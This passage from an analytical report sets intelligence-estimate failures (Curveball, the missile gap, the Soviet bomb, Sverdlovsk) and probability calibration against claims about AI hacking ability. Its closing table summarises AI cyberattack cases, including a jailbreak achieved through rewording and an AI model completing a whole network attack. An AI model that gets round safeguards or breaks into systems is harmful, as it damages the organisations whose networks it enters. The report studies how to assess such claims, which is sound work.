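Some of the fixes were simple. Defense HUMINT began reissuing a fabricator's old reports with a warning or withdrawal notice attached. In September 2004 the CIA introduced fuller descriptions of its sources, which should make it easier to tell whether ten reports came from one person or ten. Agencies that supplied human sources for a national estimate now had to check those sources' reliability, and they joined work on the estimate from the start. Later rules standardised how analysts word probabilities.

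Better information about sources would not have been enough by itself, because the CIA's weapons analysts had heard many of the doubts about Curveball and trusted him anyway. After the war, one of them investigated his story in Iraq and concluded that he had made it up. The analyst said that his office director accused him of "making waves" and that he was later asked to leave the unit. By March 2005, the CIA had still not published a corrected assessment of the tubes or of Iraq's biological weapons.

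The Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004 therefore also required the agencies to set up ways to test alternative explanations. The commission wanted the agencies to have groups that would argue against the prevailing view and be "licensed to be troublesome". It added that these critics must not always argue that the threat is worse than the analysts think, a fault it saw in Team B, a 1970s exercise in which outsiders reviewed the CIA's estimates of Soviet power.

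## Soviet weapons: one threat overestimated, two underestimated

Even after Iraq, discounting every alarming claim from intelligence agencies is not always safe. It would have worked well for Soviet long-range missiles, which American agencies overestimated for four years during the Cold War. But the first Soviet atomic bomb came years before analysts expected it, and the Soviet germ-weapons programme was larger than even its accusers said.

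### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. In October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. US intelligence had failed to predict these and almost every other important Soviet breakthrough of the time, according to *Starting to Crack a Hard Target* (David, 2020). In December the agencies estimated that the Soviets could have 500 ICBMs ready for use between mid-1960 and mid-1961. The United States planned to have 65 by 1961, and people began to speak of a "missile gap".

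The figure of 500 came from an earlier mistake about bombers, which Fred Kaplan describes in a chapter reprinted in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* (Bird and Bird), a CIA collection on the episode. American attachés counted 28 new Bison bombers at a Moscow air show in 1955, and the Air Force assumed that the Soviets had about twice as many. By 1956 the agencies were predicting 500 long-range bombers within four or five years, roughly the number that American planners thought the Soviets would need for an attack. CIA economists then studied the bombers' tail numbers and found some ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but none ending in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. This meant that the factory was building bombers in batches of five, not ten as the Air Force had assumed. When the bomber forecast proved wrong, Kaplan writes, Air Force intelligence replaced "bombers" with "ICBMs" and kept the number.

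The agencies then revised the missile forecast several times. The table shows what they expected the Soviets to have in mid-1961, when the real number of launchers was four.

| Date of estimate | Main estimate | Air Force | Army and Navy |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | Up to 500 | Agreed | Agreed |
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 185 | Low end of the main range |
| August 1960 | Between the other two | About 200 | About 50 |
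| June 1961 | 50–100 | At least 120 | "A few" |
| September 1961 | 10–25 already in place | Dissented | Agreed |

The analysts knew a good deal about the missile itself because they could monitor its test flights. But Sherman Kent, who ran the office that wrote the estimates, admitted in a February 1961 draft briefing that the evidence on production and deployment was "fragmentary and equivocal". His staff would have preferred to give no numbers, but felt the threat was too serious to leave them out. The CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970) reproduces his draft alongside an internal review from 1968.

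Analysts mainly misjudged what the Soviets would choose to do. The first Soviet ICBM worked, so analysts expected the Soviets to deploy it widely. But it was huge, needed a lot of ground equipment, and could not be kept fueled for long. The CIA review concluded that sometime in 1958 the Soviets had decided to deploy only a few and wait for better models.

The Air Force and the CIA disagreed most about how many ICBMs the Soviets would have in later years. In August 1960 the Air Force predicted 700 by mid-1963, the CIA's director about 400, and the Army and Navy 200. The Soviets had 91 launchers in mid-1963. The head of Air Force intelligence, Major General James Walsh, believed that the Soviets wanted decisive superiority, while most other agencies thought they would settle for less. A large Soviet force would also justify a large American one, which the Air Force would run, and the Army and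 Navy competed with the Air Force for money. The CIA did not buy missiles, but its forecast was still more than four times too high.

The two sides also interpreted the lack of evidence differently. In the spring of 1960, a working group examined about 95 suspected launch locations and could confirm only the known test site. CIA analysts calculated from American experience that 500 missiles would require up to 500,000 construction workers, who should have been easy to detect. The Air Force replied that US intelligence was failing to see them. Officers at Strategic Air Command, which ran the American nuclear bombers, said the Soviets were hiding missiles in barn silos and monasteries. The Air Force had a point, since spy planes had left much of the country unphotographed. But the same argument could be used to explain any number of failed searches, as could the CIA's later argument about Iraq's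 mobile factories.

### How leaked figures shaped the debate

In the summer of 1958 Senator Stuart Symington, a Democrat with presidential ambitions, heard from Thomas Lanphier that CIA staff were undercounting Soviet missile tests. Lanphier had friends in the Air Force and worked for Convair, which made the American Atlas missile. The CIA had counted six ICBM tests. A committee led by an Air Force colonel looked for more and found none. It suspected that Lanphier's sources had also counted tests of shorter-range missiles.

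Lanphier had noticed a real contradiction. Convair needed at least twenty tests before it could call a missile ready, so the Soviets could hardly go from six tests to 100 working missiles within a year or two. He thought the test count must be too low, but over the following months the CIA reluctantly concluded that the forecast was wrong and the Soviets would have fewer missiles than it had predicted.

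Symington took his complaint to President Eisenhower, who was sceptical about the new gap because he had asked an aide to find out what had happened to the bomber gap. But Eisenhower would not tell Symington about the U-2 spy plane or the American radar in Turkey, so he could not explain why he trusted the lower count. Most of Symington's allies heard only the Air Force's figures. Military Wiki quotes John F. Kennedy, then a senator, as saying that "the nation was losing the satellite-missile race".

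Experts outside the government had the same problem. After 1958, strategists at RAND, a research organisation that worked for the Air Force, received estimates only from their sponsor. They tested their conclusions by assuming 150 or 250 Soviet missiles instead of 500, which seemed cautious to them, but they did not know that some agencies expected 50.

Critics suspected a trick when the agencies lowered their figures. In January 1960 the defence secretary, Thomas Gates, said the missile gap had disappeared because the agencies now estimated what the Soviets intended to build rather than what they could. A week later senators questioned the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, for hours about this change of "yardstick". The new method was better, but the senators could not see the evidence behind it.

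### The satellite photographs

On 1 May 1960 the Soviets shot down a U-2 on its way to photograph suspected missile sites, and the flights over their territory ended. In August the first successful Corona satellite brought back more usable film of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights combined. Bird and Bird point out that the agencies had to prove a negative, which meant covering every place where the missiles could be. Over the next year, photo interpreters found that the suspected sites were either not missile sites or only in the early stages of construction.

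Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the Americans and the British, told them in spring 1961 that the missile gap was a hoax. His word alone was not enough evidence, but it matched the photographs. On 21 September the agencies cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. Four days later the columnist Joseph Alsop, who had promoted the missile gap, published the main finding. By then the United States had been ahead for some time, probably since 1959.

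The Army and Navy had come closest, but few people in the CIA or the Air Force had taken them seriously. One reason was that both services stood to benefit from a low number. Another was that the Navy's intelligence chief, Keith Brewer, had refused for years to believe that the first Soviet atomic test had happened.

### The bomb that came early

In July 1949 a committee of American agencies estimated that the Soviets would complete their first atomic bomb in mid-1950 at the earliest and probably in mid-1953. The Soviets tested one on 29 August. On 20 September CIA analysts who had not heard about the test repeated the 1953 date, as Burr (2009) found in declassified documents. President Truman announced the test three days later.

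The forecast had become worse as the analysts worked on it, according to Steury's *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (2005). In October 1946 they gave a range of 1950 to 1953 for the first Soviet bomb. By July 1948 the CIA called mid-1950 only "remotely possible" and mid-1953 the most probable date in its *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*. It had learned that Soviet leaders were unhappy with the project's progress in 1947.

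The analysts' biggest mistake was to believe, from prewar geological surveys, that the Soviets had too little good uranium ore for a large programme. But a source at a chemical plant in Soviet-occupied Germany reported that it was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, roughly a hundred times US calcium production. The only plausible use for so much pure calcium was to extract uranium metal from ore, and 30 tons a month was enough for up to 60 tons of uranium. Shipping papers showed some of the calcium going to a uranium plant near Moscow.

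The analysts understood that this implied two large reactors. In June 1947 they wrote that a project of that size "cannot be supported by the estimated reserves of uranium ore", and they kept their estimate of the reserves. They should have questioned the old surveys instead, because the calcium was new evidence from someone with direct access. The Soviets were already mining usable ore in the Urals.

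The analysts also based their timetable on the American project, assuming that the Soviets were at the stage the Americans had reached in December 1942 and would progress no faster than the Americans had from there. But the Soviets knew that a bomb could work and, by Burr's account, spying on the American project had saved them a year or two. Steury notes that CIA analysts denied as late as 1950 that the spying had helped.

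A State Department note attached to the July 1949 estimate said that "positive reliable intelligence" now supported what had been educated guesses. The intelligence showed that the Soviets were producing heavy water, which one type of reactor needs. If they relied on that type alone, the note said, they could not make enough fuel for a bomb before mid-1951. The note did not rule out a graphite reactor, but said there were not even rumours of the Soviets producing suitable graphite. After the test, the CIA's *Estimate of Status of Atomic Warfare in the USSR* (1949) concluded that at least one production reactor must have been running since about October 1948, nine months before the July estimate.

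CIA director Roscoe Hillenkoetter told Congress in October that the error was only "a few months", which was roughly true of the earliest date, mid-1950. The committee's chairman, Senator Brien McMahon, then read out the most probable date, which was wrong by almost four years.

Analysts discovered the mistake through new evidence, not by rethinking the evidence they had. On 3 September an Air Force weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska picked up radioactive dust on its filters. The detection system had raised 111 earlier alarms, all with natural causes, so the scientists had reason to be careful. They collected more air and rainwater, several laboratories analysed the samples, and British aircraft found the same debris. The dust showed that the Soviets had exploded a plutonium bomb, and roughly when. The system had been operating routinely only since that spring.

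The surprise helped prompt a government report in April 1950 that called for massive military spending, and Burr writes that the bomb emboldened Stalin to support North Korea's invasion of the South. Truman's government had to respond to both without the years of warning its analysts had led it to expect.

### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979, an anthrax outbreak killed at least 60 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials later blamed meat from infected animals. American agencies suspected Compound 19, a military laboratory in the city. If the laboratory was making anthrax for weapons, the Soviet Union was violating the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972.

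The American case was circumstantial at first. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) describes signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around the compound and a visit by the Soviet defence minister. Much of the rest was rumour. According to Meselson's *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, the first published report with the correct place and time came from an anonymous source in a Russian-language magazine in Frankfurt.

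Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist asked by the CIA to examine the evidence, had good reasons for doubt. Deaths had continued for nearly two months, but experts thought that inhaled anthrax made people ill within days. American analysts suggested that some of the later victims had eaten contaminated meat, but Meselson saw no evidence of intestinal anthrax in their reports. An American professor living in Sverdlovsk had noticed nothing unusual. The same agencies had accused Soviet allies of using a poison called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia, an accusation that turned out to be unsubstantiated.

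In 1988 Soviet doctors visited the United States and described 96 cases, 79 of them intestinal and 17 on the skin. Meselson called their explanation "completely plausible and consistent" with what scientists knew about anthrax. It was possible, since anthrax had long been common among livestock in the region. But the doctors' evidence came from a government that had a strong motive to lie and would not let independent investigators into the city. Meselson knew a visit was needed and kept asking for one.

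Meselson's team was able to investigate in Sverdlovsk after the Soviet Union collapsed. Boris Yeltsin, the new Russian president, had been the Communist Party chief there in 1979, and in May 1992 he said that the KGB had admitted that military work caused the outbreak. The team visited that June and again in August 1993. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the team worked from a list of the dead, gravestones, interviews with families and notes that local pathologists had kept from 42 autopsies.

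Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994), in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, mapped where 66 victims had probably been during the day in the first week of April. They placed 57 in a narrow strip running about four kilometres from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city, and three more lived nearby. Nine victims lived and normally worked outside the affected part of the city, but five had attended military classes at a base beside the compound, starting on Monday 2 April. The wind blew along the strip for hours that day and rarely did so again that month. Sheep and cattle also died in six villages on the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. Tainted meat could have made people ill anywhere in the city, so it would be an extraordinary coincidence if the cases it caused lined up with the wind on one particular day.

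The team also resolved Meselson's doubt about the late deaths. Experiments on monkeys had shown that spores can survive in the lungs for weeks, and the last victim to die in Sverdlovsk fell ill about six weeks after the release. American analysts had therefore identified the right source but misunderstood the later deaths. In some reports, they had also relayed estimates of up to 2,000 dead.

The map could not show what the laboratory had been doing. Meselson and colleagues estimated that the laboratory had released between a few milligrams and almost a gram of spores, an amount small enough to have come from legal, defensive research. The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency had estimated up to ten kilograms. William Patrick, a veteran of the American germ-weapons programme, said that he and other experts "hooted" at the lower figure. The team's range was wide because it depended on how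 many spores it takes to kill a person, and results from experiments on monkeys varied widely.

People from inside the Soviet programme supplied much of the rest. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, the programme's main organisation, said that Compound 19 had produced anthrax on an industrial scale. Others who had worked in the programme said that maintenance staff had failed to replace a filter. Defectors can invent such accounts, as Curveball did, but in 1995 an American team visited the plant in Kazakhstan that had replaced the one in Sverdlovsk. It could produce an estimated 300 tons of anthrax spores in 220 days. Wampler and Blanton conclude that the American accusations of the 1980s had "understated the problem".

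### Would the same corrections work for software?

Analysts could use Corona satellite photographs to correct the missile estimates because missiles need launch sites, which they expected to find near railways. Once the satellites had covered the likely areas, analysts could conclude that the missing missiles did not exist. An AI model is a file, but satellites can photograph the data centres that train and run models, and the size of these buildings limits how many copies can run at once. However, the photographs can't reveal whether a model can break into a well-defended network or only write emails.

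Testing the model directly doesn't fully solve this problem, because a failure may mean only that the testers stopped too early. Mythos's scores suggested this, since they were still rising at its token limit. Testers have no equivalent of the railway map, so they can't tell when they have looked everywhere.

Indicators of compromise, such as those Anthropic kept from the public in 2025, are partly comparable to radioactive dust. They can confirm a break-in but not whether an AI carried it out, whereas the debris in the Air Force's filters had no innocent explanation. An AI test inside a closed laboratory may leave no trace outside it.

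Access is the most promising of the three. Meselson's team arrived 13 years after the events and had to reconstruct them from graves and memories, but testers with a copy of a model can repeat an experiment the same day. They still need the owner's permission. The Soviet government refused to let outsiders investigate for years, and a hostile state would probably refuse testers too. Outsiders would then have to depend on insiders like Penkovsky and Alibek, and would need a way to check their claims.

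Software also shortens the time between a first success and a large force. The Soviets needed years to go from one working missile to 91 launchers, and the American estimates wrongly assumed a much faster buildup. The owner of an AI model that has succeeded once can copy it onto as many machines as they can afford. Treating one working AI system as the start of a large force is therefore less of a mistake than it was with missiles, and an underestimate like the one in 1949 would leave less time to recover.

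## How well officials and analysts judge probabilities

In March 1951 American intelligence agencies wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's planning staff asked Sherman Kent, who later ran the office behind the missile estimates, what odds they had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the official, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording with him the same question, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

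Kent's *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) uses a photograph of an airfield to distinguish three kinds of statement. The length of the runway is a known fact. Whether the airfield is military is knowable, but the analyst has only circumstantial evidence. Whether the country will lengthen the runway may be unknowable, because its leaders may not have decided. An AI capability claim is like the claim that the airfield is military, because it concerns the present and somebody with the right access could settle it.

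Kent also disliked words that let a writer avoid making a judgement. He thought "reportedly" was the worst, because reports range from almost certain truth to almost certain nonsense and the word doesn't indicate where a given report falls. Several headlines about Mythos and the classified systems used the word.

### Putting numbers on words

Kent's remedy was a chart that gave each of five expressions a range of odds. He wanted analysts to reserve "possible", with no adjective, for important things whose odds they could not estimate. Some colleagues, whom he called the "poets", objected that he was giving language a bogus precision. Kent was evidently right to worry about "possible". Wark, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, surveyed 240 analysts and 63 policy officers, who largely agreed on the meanings of "probable" and "likely" but not on the meaning of "possible".

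The Defense Intelligence Agency tried printing percentages in two of its main publications in January 1976, according to a CIA article. US agencies now use a scale of words set by ICD 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from ODNI, the office that coordinates them. The table compares this scale with Kent's chart.

| Directive's terms | Directive's range | Kent's nearest term | Kent's range |
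|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Almost certainly not | 2–12% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | None | |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Probably not | 20–40% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Chances about even | 40–60% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Probable | 63–87% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | None | |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 87–99% |

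Words such as "likely" cover a wide range of probabilities. Two analysts can agree that something is "likely" when one thinks the odds are barely better than even and the other thinks they are four to one.

The directive also separates probability from analytic confidence, which is the analyst's rating of how good the basis for a judgement is. Suppose one analyst gives an AI a 50% chance of breaking into a certain network because it succeeded in 50 of 100 tests, and another says 50% because she knows nothing about it. The first analyst has a much better basis for his estimate, so one more successful test should barely change it but should change hers a lot. Analysts must not put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because readers easily take "high confidence" to mean "very likely".

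Analysts must also explain the basis for their confidence. The National Intelligence University lists the October 2002 estimate on Iraq among those that used confidence ratings without explaining them. An explanation would have shown readers that the estimate's "high confidence" about germ weapons depended mainly on one man.

Without such rules, readers may fill the gaps with their own opinions. To compare intelligence reports with an internal prediction market, Stastny and Lehner asked analysts to read the reports and infer the implied probabilities. *Too soon to tell*, a commentary on their work, points out that the inferred probabilities closely tracked the readers' own beliefs. The comparison may therefore have measured the readers' skill as much as the reports' accuracy.

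### How to score a forecaster

A shared vocabulary tells the reader what an analyst means, but the analyst may still be wrong. Researchers therefore measure two skills. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the judged things turn out true, so a calibrated analyst's 80% judgements come true 80% of the time. Discrimination is the ability to tell true statements from false ones by giving them different probabilities. The Brier score reflects both:

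Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

Suppose three analysts judge the same ten claims about what AI systems can do, and later tests show that five are true. Ana gives five claims an 80% chance of being true, and four of them are. She gives the other five a 20% chance, and one of them is true. Eight of her judgements each have a squared error of 0.2² = 0.04, and the other two each have a squared error of 0.8² = 0.64. The total is 1.6, so her average is 0.16. Ben sorts the claims as she does but gives them chances of 100% and 0%. Carl gives every claim a 50% chance.

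| Analyst | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (80% and 20%) | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Ben (100% and 0%) | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| Carl (always 50%) | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The calibration error is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the share of claims that proved true, which for Ben is (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04. Discrimination is the average squared gap between each group's share of true claims and the overall share, here (0.8 − 0.5)² = 0.09. The Brier score equals the uncertainty in the questions minus discrimination plus calibration error. The uncertainty is the overall share of true claims times the share of false ones, here 0.25. Ben separates true claims from false ones as well as Ana does, but he overstates his confidence. Carl is perfectly calibrated, but his probabilities don't help readers tell which claims are true.

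Ten forecasts are too few to show how accurate an analyst is. An analyst who is right 60% of the time has about a one-in-six chance of getting at least eight out of ten right. Serious studies need hundreds of judgements, which intelligence agencies have rarely collected.

### Canadian analysts: accurate and slightly too cautious

In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) scored 1,514 forecasts made between 2005 and 2011 by 15 analysts in the Middle East and Africa division of a Canadian government unit. The analysts had given probabilities as numbers, such as "9/10", in internal versions of their reports. Two experts from outside the division later determined what had happened.

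The analysts did very well. They were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases, and their Brier score was 0.074. Someone who gave every event the same probability, equal to the share of events that occurred, would have scored 0.240.

The forecasters erred mostly by being underconfident. The researchers corrected for this by turning a stated 75% into 90% and a stated 90% into certainty, which cut the typical calibration error from about 13 percentage points to under 5. But they tested the correction on the same forecasts they had fitted it to, so it would probably do less well on new ones. They also warned other agencies not to copy it without first studying their own forecasts.

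The sample may make the analysts look more accurate than they are. About a fifth of the numerical forecasts were too vague to judge clearly, so the researchers left them out of the main result. The Brier score stayed below 0.10 when they included such cases. The analysts could also have chosen easy questions. In a follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes examined 3,622 forecasts and could score 2,013, which used words such as "likely". They again found good calibration and some underconfidence, and they found no support for the idea that the questions were mainly easy.

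### National security officials: far too sure

*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) reports almost the opposite result. Jeffrey Friedman, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, surveyed 1,894 military and civilian officials between 2015 and 2023 while they studied at four defence colleges in North America and Europe. The officials came from more than forty NATO allies and partners. Each estimated how likely each of 30 to 40 statements was to be true, which produced 63,130 judgements in total. Most statements concerned present facts, such as whether NATO members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

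When officials said 90%, the statement was true about 57% of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, so a typical official would have done better by answering 50% to every question. The statements they rated more likely were true more often, so they did know something, but their overconfidence outweighed the value of that knowledge. Friedman calculated that 96% of them would have scored better by moving every answer towards 50%.

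The officials also leaned towards believing whatever statement they were asked about. Friedman asked some of them, for example, whether Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS, and asked others whether ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The average probabilities for the two versions should add up to 100%, but across 280 such pairs they added up to 110%. He suggests that people find it easier to imagine how a claim might be true than how it might be false.

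Friedman also had some officials use US intelligence analysts' terms for probability, to test whether a scale of words would help. Such a scale makes an official's meaning clearer but doesn't reduce overconfidence. When these officials called something "almost certain", it was true 68% of the time, far below the 95% that the directive's band now requires.

A short warning made officials' judgments slightly more accurate. A randomly chosen group spent about two minutes reading that earlier participants had been overconfident, and their Brier score was 0.274, against 0.291 for the others (lower is better). Friedman calls the problem tractable, and almost all the improvement came from greater caution. But even the warned officials did worse on average than Carl would have, and each official took only one survey, so it is unknown how long the effect lasts.

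### Why the groups differ

The officials answered quickly and alone, and their questions covered military, economic and political affairs. The Canadian analysts wrote about regions they knew and had time to consult colleagues. A manager reviewed each forecast, and the analysts had to defend it to sceptical readers. Mandel and Barnes think this accountability explains much of the analysts' caution. That explanation fits their finding that analysts were most underconfident on hard and important questions, where a mistake would harm them most.

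The choice of questions may matter as much. Friedman picked the statements in his surveys, and a set of surprising facts can make almost anyone look overconfident. Analysts mostly choose which forecasts to put in a report, so they can leave out things they know little about. Friedman's comparison group partly supports this explanation. When 775 people recruited online took one of his surveys, they were roughly as overconfident as the officials. That could mean that officials are no better than the public at judging probabilities, or that the questions made both groups look overconfident.

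IARPA, a US agency that funds intelligence research, ran forecasting tournaments in which volunteers answered questions they had not chosen, could update their answers, and were scored for years. By Friedman's account, events that forecasters on the best-known team, the Good Judgment Project, rated at 95% happened about 85% of the time, while statements that the officials he studied rated at 95% were true only 62% of the time. The two groups answered different questions, so skill may explain only part of the gap. Training in probability helped the volunteers, and teams did about 10% better than people working alone, according to Pharmacy Times' *Teams Better Than Individuals at Intelligence Analysis, Research Finds*.

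Feedback is another possible explanation. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast*, a study of predictions about COVID-19, notes that weather forecasters are particularly well calibrated. They find out the next day whether it rained. But in *Improving medical residents' self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy*, 69 trainee doctors diagnosed 12 cases, about half of them with feedback. They were slightly overconfident on average, and feedback made no significant difference, though 12 cases may have been too few to learn from. The study is relevant here because a diagnosis, like a capability claim, is a judgement about a present fact.

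Friedman advises people to treat a likely outcome as closer to 60% than 90%, and to apply the same correction to advice from others. This is sensible for an official's first impression but would make a good analyst's forecast less accurate. If 95% of the claims an analyst rates at 90% are true, a reader who accepts the analyst's estimates gets a Brier score of 0.05 on them, while one who lowers each estimate to 60% gets a worse score of 0.17. Mandel and Tetlock argue in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* that agencies make a similar mistake by training analysts to avoid overconfidence while virtually ignoring underconfidence.

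### Grading the source and the story separately

Probability scales grade the conclusion. Military attachés in Kent's time also graded each incoming report with a letter and a number, such as A-2 or F-6, and NATO uses a scale of this type. The letter, from A to F, rates how reliable the source has been. The number rates the information itself:

| Number | Meaning in Kent's account |
|---|---|
| 1 | Further sources, independent or reliable, confirm it |
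| 2 | Likely to be true |
| 3 | "Possibly true" |
| 4 | Open to doubt |
| 5 | Likely to be false |
| 6 | No basis for a judgement |

Rating the source separately from the story is useful because a story can be true or false however reliable its source is. On such a scale, Curveball, the source of the claims about Iraq's germ factories, might have received an F, for a source nobody could judge, and a 2 or 3 for his story. Those ratings would have been harder to misread than the word "credible" in the 2002 estimate.

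The scale is harder to apply to a relayed claim, however. For Warner's remark about Mythos, the letter could rate Warner, General Rudd or the staff who ran the test, and unless the grade specifies which, readers can't tell where the chain is least reliable. A grade of 1 requires independent confirmation, which nobody can establish without knowing where the claim came from.

People also apply such gradings inconsistently. Kent complained that "possibly true" sat in the middle of the scale, as if it meant even odds, when he took it to mean only that something was neither certain nor impossible. He found that analysts of aerial photographs used "probable" where he would have said "almost certain". More recently, Marcoci and colleagues tested whether raters could apply the US analytic standards consistently to intelligence reports. According to *Judgment and Decision Making Under Uncertainty*,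 an editorial on the research, single raters were unreliable, and a dependable assessment took at least three. Grading one source is a smaller task than judging a whole report, but a letter and a number from a single officer probably deserve similar caution.

### What carries over to claims about AI

None of these studies tested officials on what AI systems can do, and which study is most relevant to a claim depends on how the claim was produced. A senator who repeats a striking sentence at a hearing is in roughly the position of Friedman's officials, giving a first impression of a present fact. If an intelligence agency wrote a formal assessment of Mythos, with named analysts, reviewers and stated probabilities, the Canadian results would be the better guide. A remark by someone who reads such assessments is not necessarily as accurate as the assessments themselves.

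Feedback is scarcer for AI claims than for most of the forecasts in these studies. An analyst who predicts an election learns the result within months, but an official who says that an AI broke into a secret network may never find out whether it did. The records stay secret, and the agency moves on to a newer model. Companies get some feedback when outsiders test their models, but only on claims precise enough to test. Mandel and Barnes could not have scored a forecast as vague as "the model can hack."

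The tendency to believe a claim is easier to counter. Asking only whether Mythos broke into classified systems encourages the listener to imagine that it did. Friedman recommends spreading the probability over several explanations. For Warner's remark, that means assigning a probability to each of the four events that could explain it, with the total adding up to 100%.

### Sceptics have been wrong about AI too

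The judgement of experts and forecasters needs checking too, as does that of officials and companies. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, asked 169 people for predictions about AI and other risks. Some were experts in the subject, and others were "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how they did on four questions about AI progress.

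| What AI achieved | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a mathematics test | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

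One event that someone gave a 2.3% chance proves little, since unlikely events sometimes happen. All four results went the same way, but they are closely related, because a single burst of progress in language models would raise every score. They are more like one big mistake than four separate ones. The same forecasters were too optimistic about green hydrogen and carbon capture, so they were not underestimating technology in general.

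The latest figures fit the same pattern. In a survey from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the institute asked its panel how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by the time a skilled person would need. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median answers of 3.4 hours from experts and 3.5 from superforecasters. On 8 May the testing organisation METR put an early version of Mythos at 3 hours and 6 minutes, so AI had already made most of the predicted gain with more than seven months of the year left.

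AI's progress in mathematics surprised people even more. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for a feat of this kind was about 2054. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that AI seems to have solved one of the problems in September 2026, though mathematicians may need several years to validate the result formally. By October, AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd includes himself among those who were wrong, having put the chance of a Millennium Prize result by the end of 2027 at 7%. He found that AI company leaders were the main group whose forecasts were too optimistic,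 and only slightly so.

People who follow AI closely have done better, though they underestimated its hacking ability. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey of 421 people, most of whom worked in or studied AI and expected rapid progress. Their median forecasts for the end of 2025 were nearly exact on two of the five tests and a little high on a programming test. But they expected AI to solve 62% of Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, and it solved 82%. Some had assumed that companies would avoid publishing high scores that might attract scrutiny.

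A few forecasters overestimated the pace of AI progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described AI advancing quickly to superhuman ability. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their own scenario, and they raised this estimate to about 75% in July. Todd cites a later range of 70 to 90%.

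These are mostly forecasts, and a poor forecaster of future AI may still be a good judge of what a model can do today. But both judgements start from a view of how advanced AI is. A listener who thinks AI is far from breaking into secure networks will give a claim such as Warner's very low odds before considering its source. A report with a likelihood ratio of 9, the figure for one relay in the invented example of a garbled message, would raise a listener from 10% to 50%, but a sceptic who started at 2% only to about 16%. The record on AI progress is a good reason for the sceptic to reconsider the 2%. It doesn't affect the likelihood ratio, which depends on who saw the test and how the story reached the public.

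## What the cases share, and what a usable report would contain

How much a report should change a listener's mind depends on facts that rarely accompany it. The table lists those facts for seven claims. A relay is a person or organisation that passed the claim on before it reached the public or, for the Fable jailbreak, the Commerce Department. A dash marks questions that do not apply to claims about weapons.

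| | Warner's remark, 2026 | Eligible Receiver, 1997 | Fable jailbreak, 2026 | Zero Energy test, 2026 | Spying campaign, 2025 | Curveball, 2000–03 | Missile gap, 1957–61 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-hand observer | Unnamed testers | The Red Team | Amazon researchers | AI Security Institute | Anthropic staff, from records | Curveball, who lied | Nobody, before satellites |
| Relays | At least 2 | 1 | At least 2 | 0 | 0 | At least 4 | 2, for Symington's figures |
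| Starting access | Not stated | None, then passwords from bins | The programs' code | A foothold, no passwords | Apparently none | — | — |
| Human help | Not stated | 25 people, no AI | Rewording and manual steps | None during the attack | Framework, targets, approvals | — | — |
| Time and attempts | "Hours" | 4 days, after 3½ months' study | Not published | All 23 completed runs worked | Hours per phase, about 30 targets | — | — |
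| Defenders | Not stated | Real staff | None | Automated controls only | Real organisations | — | — |
| Outcome reached | Break-ins, or only flaws found | Real systems entered, some disrupted | Flaws found, one exploit | Whole attack completed | A "handful" of break-ins | No factories existed | 4 launchers, not 500 |
| Baseline | Not stated | Ordinary tools only | Other models did the same, by Anthropic's account | An older model failed | Not stated | — | — |
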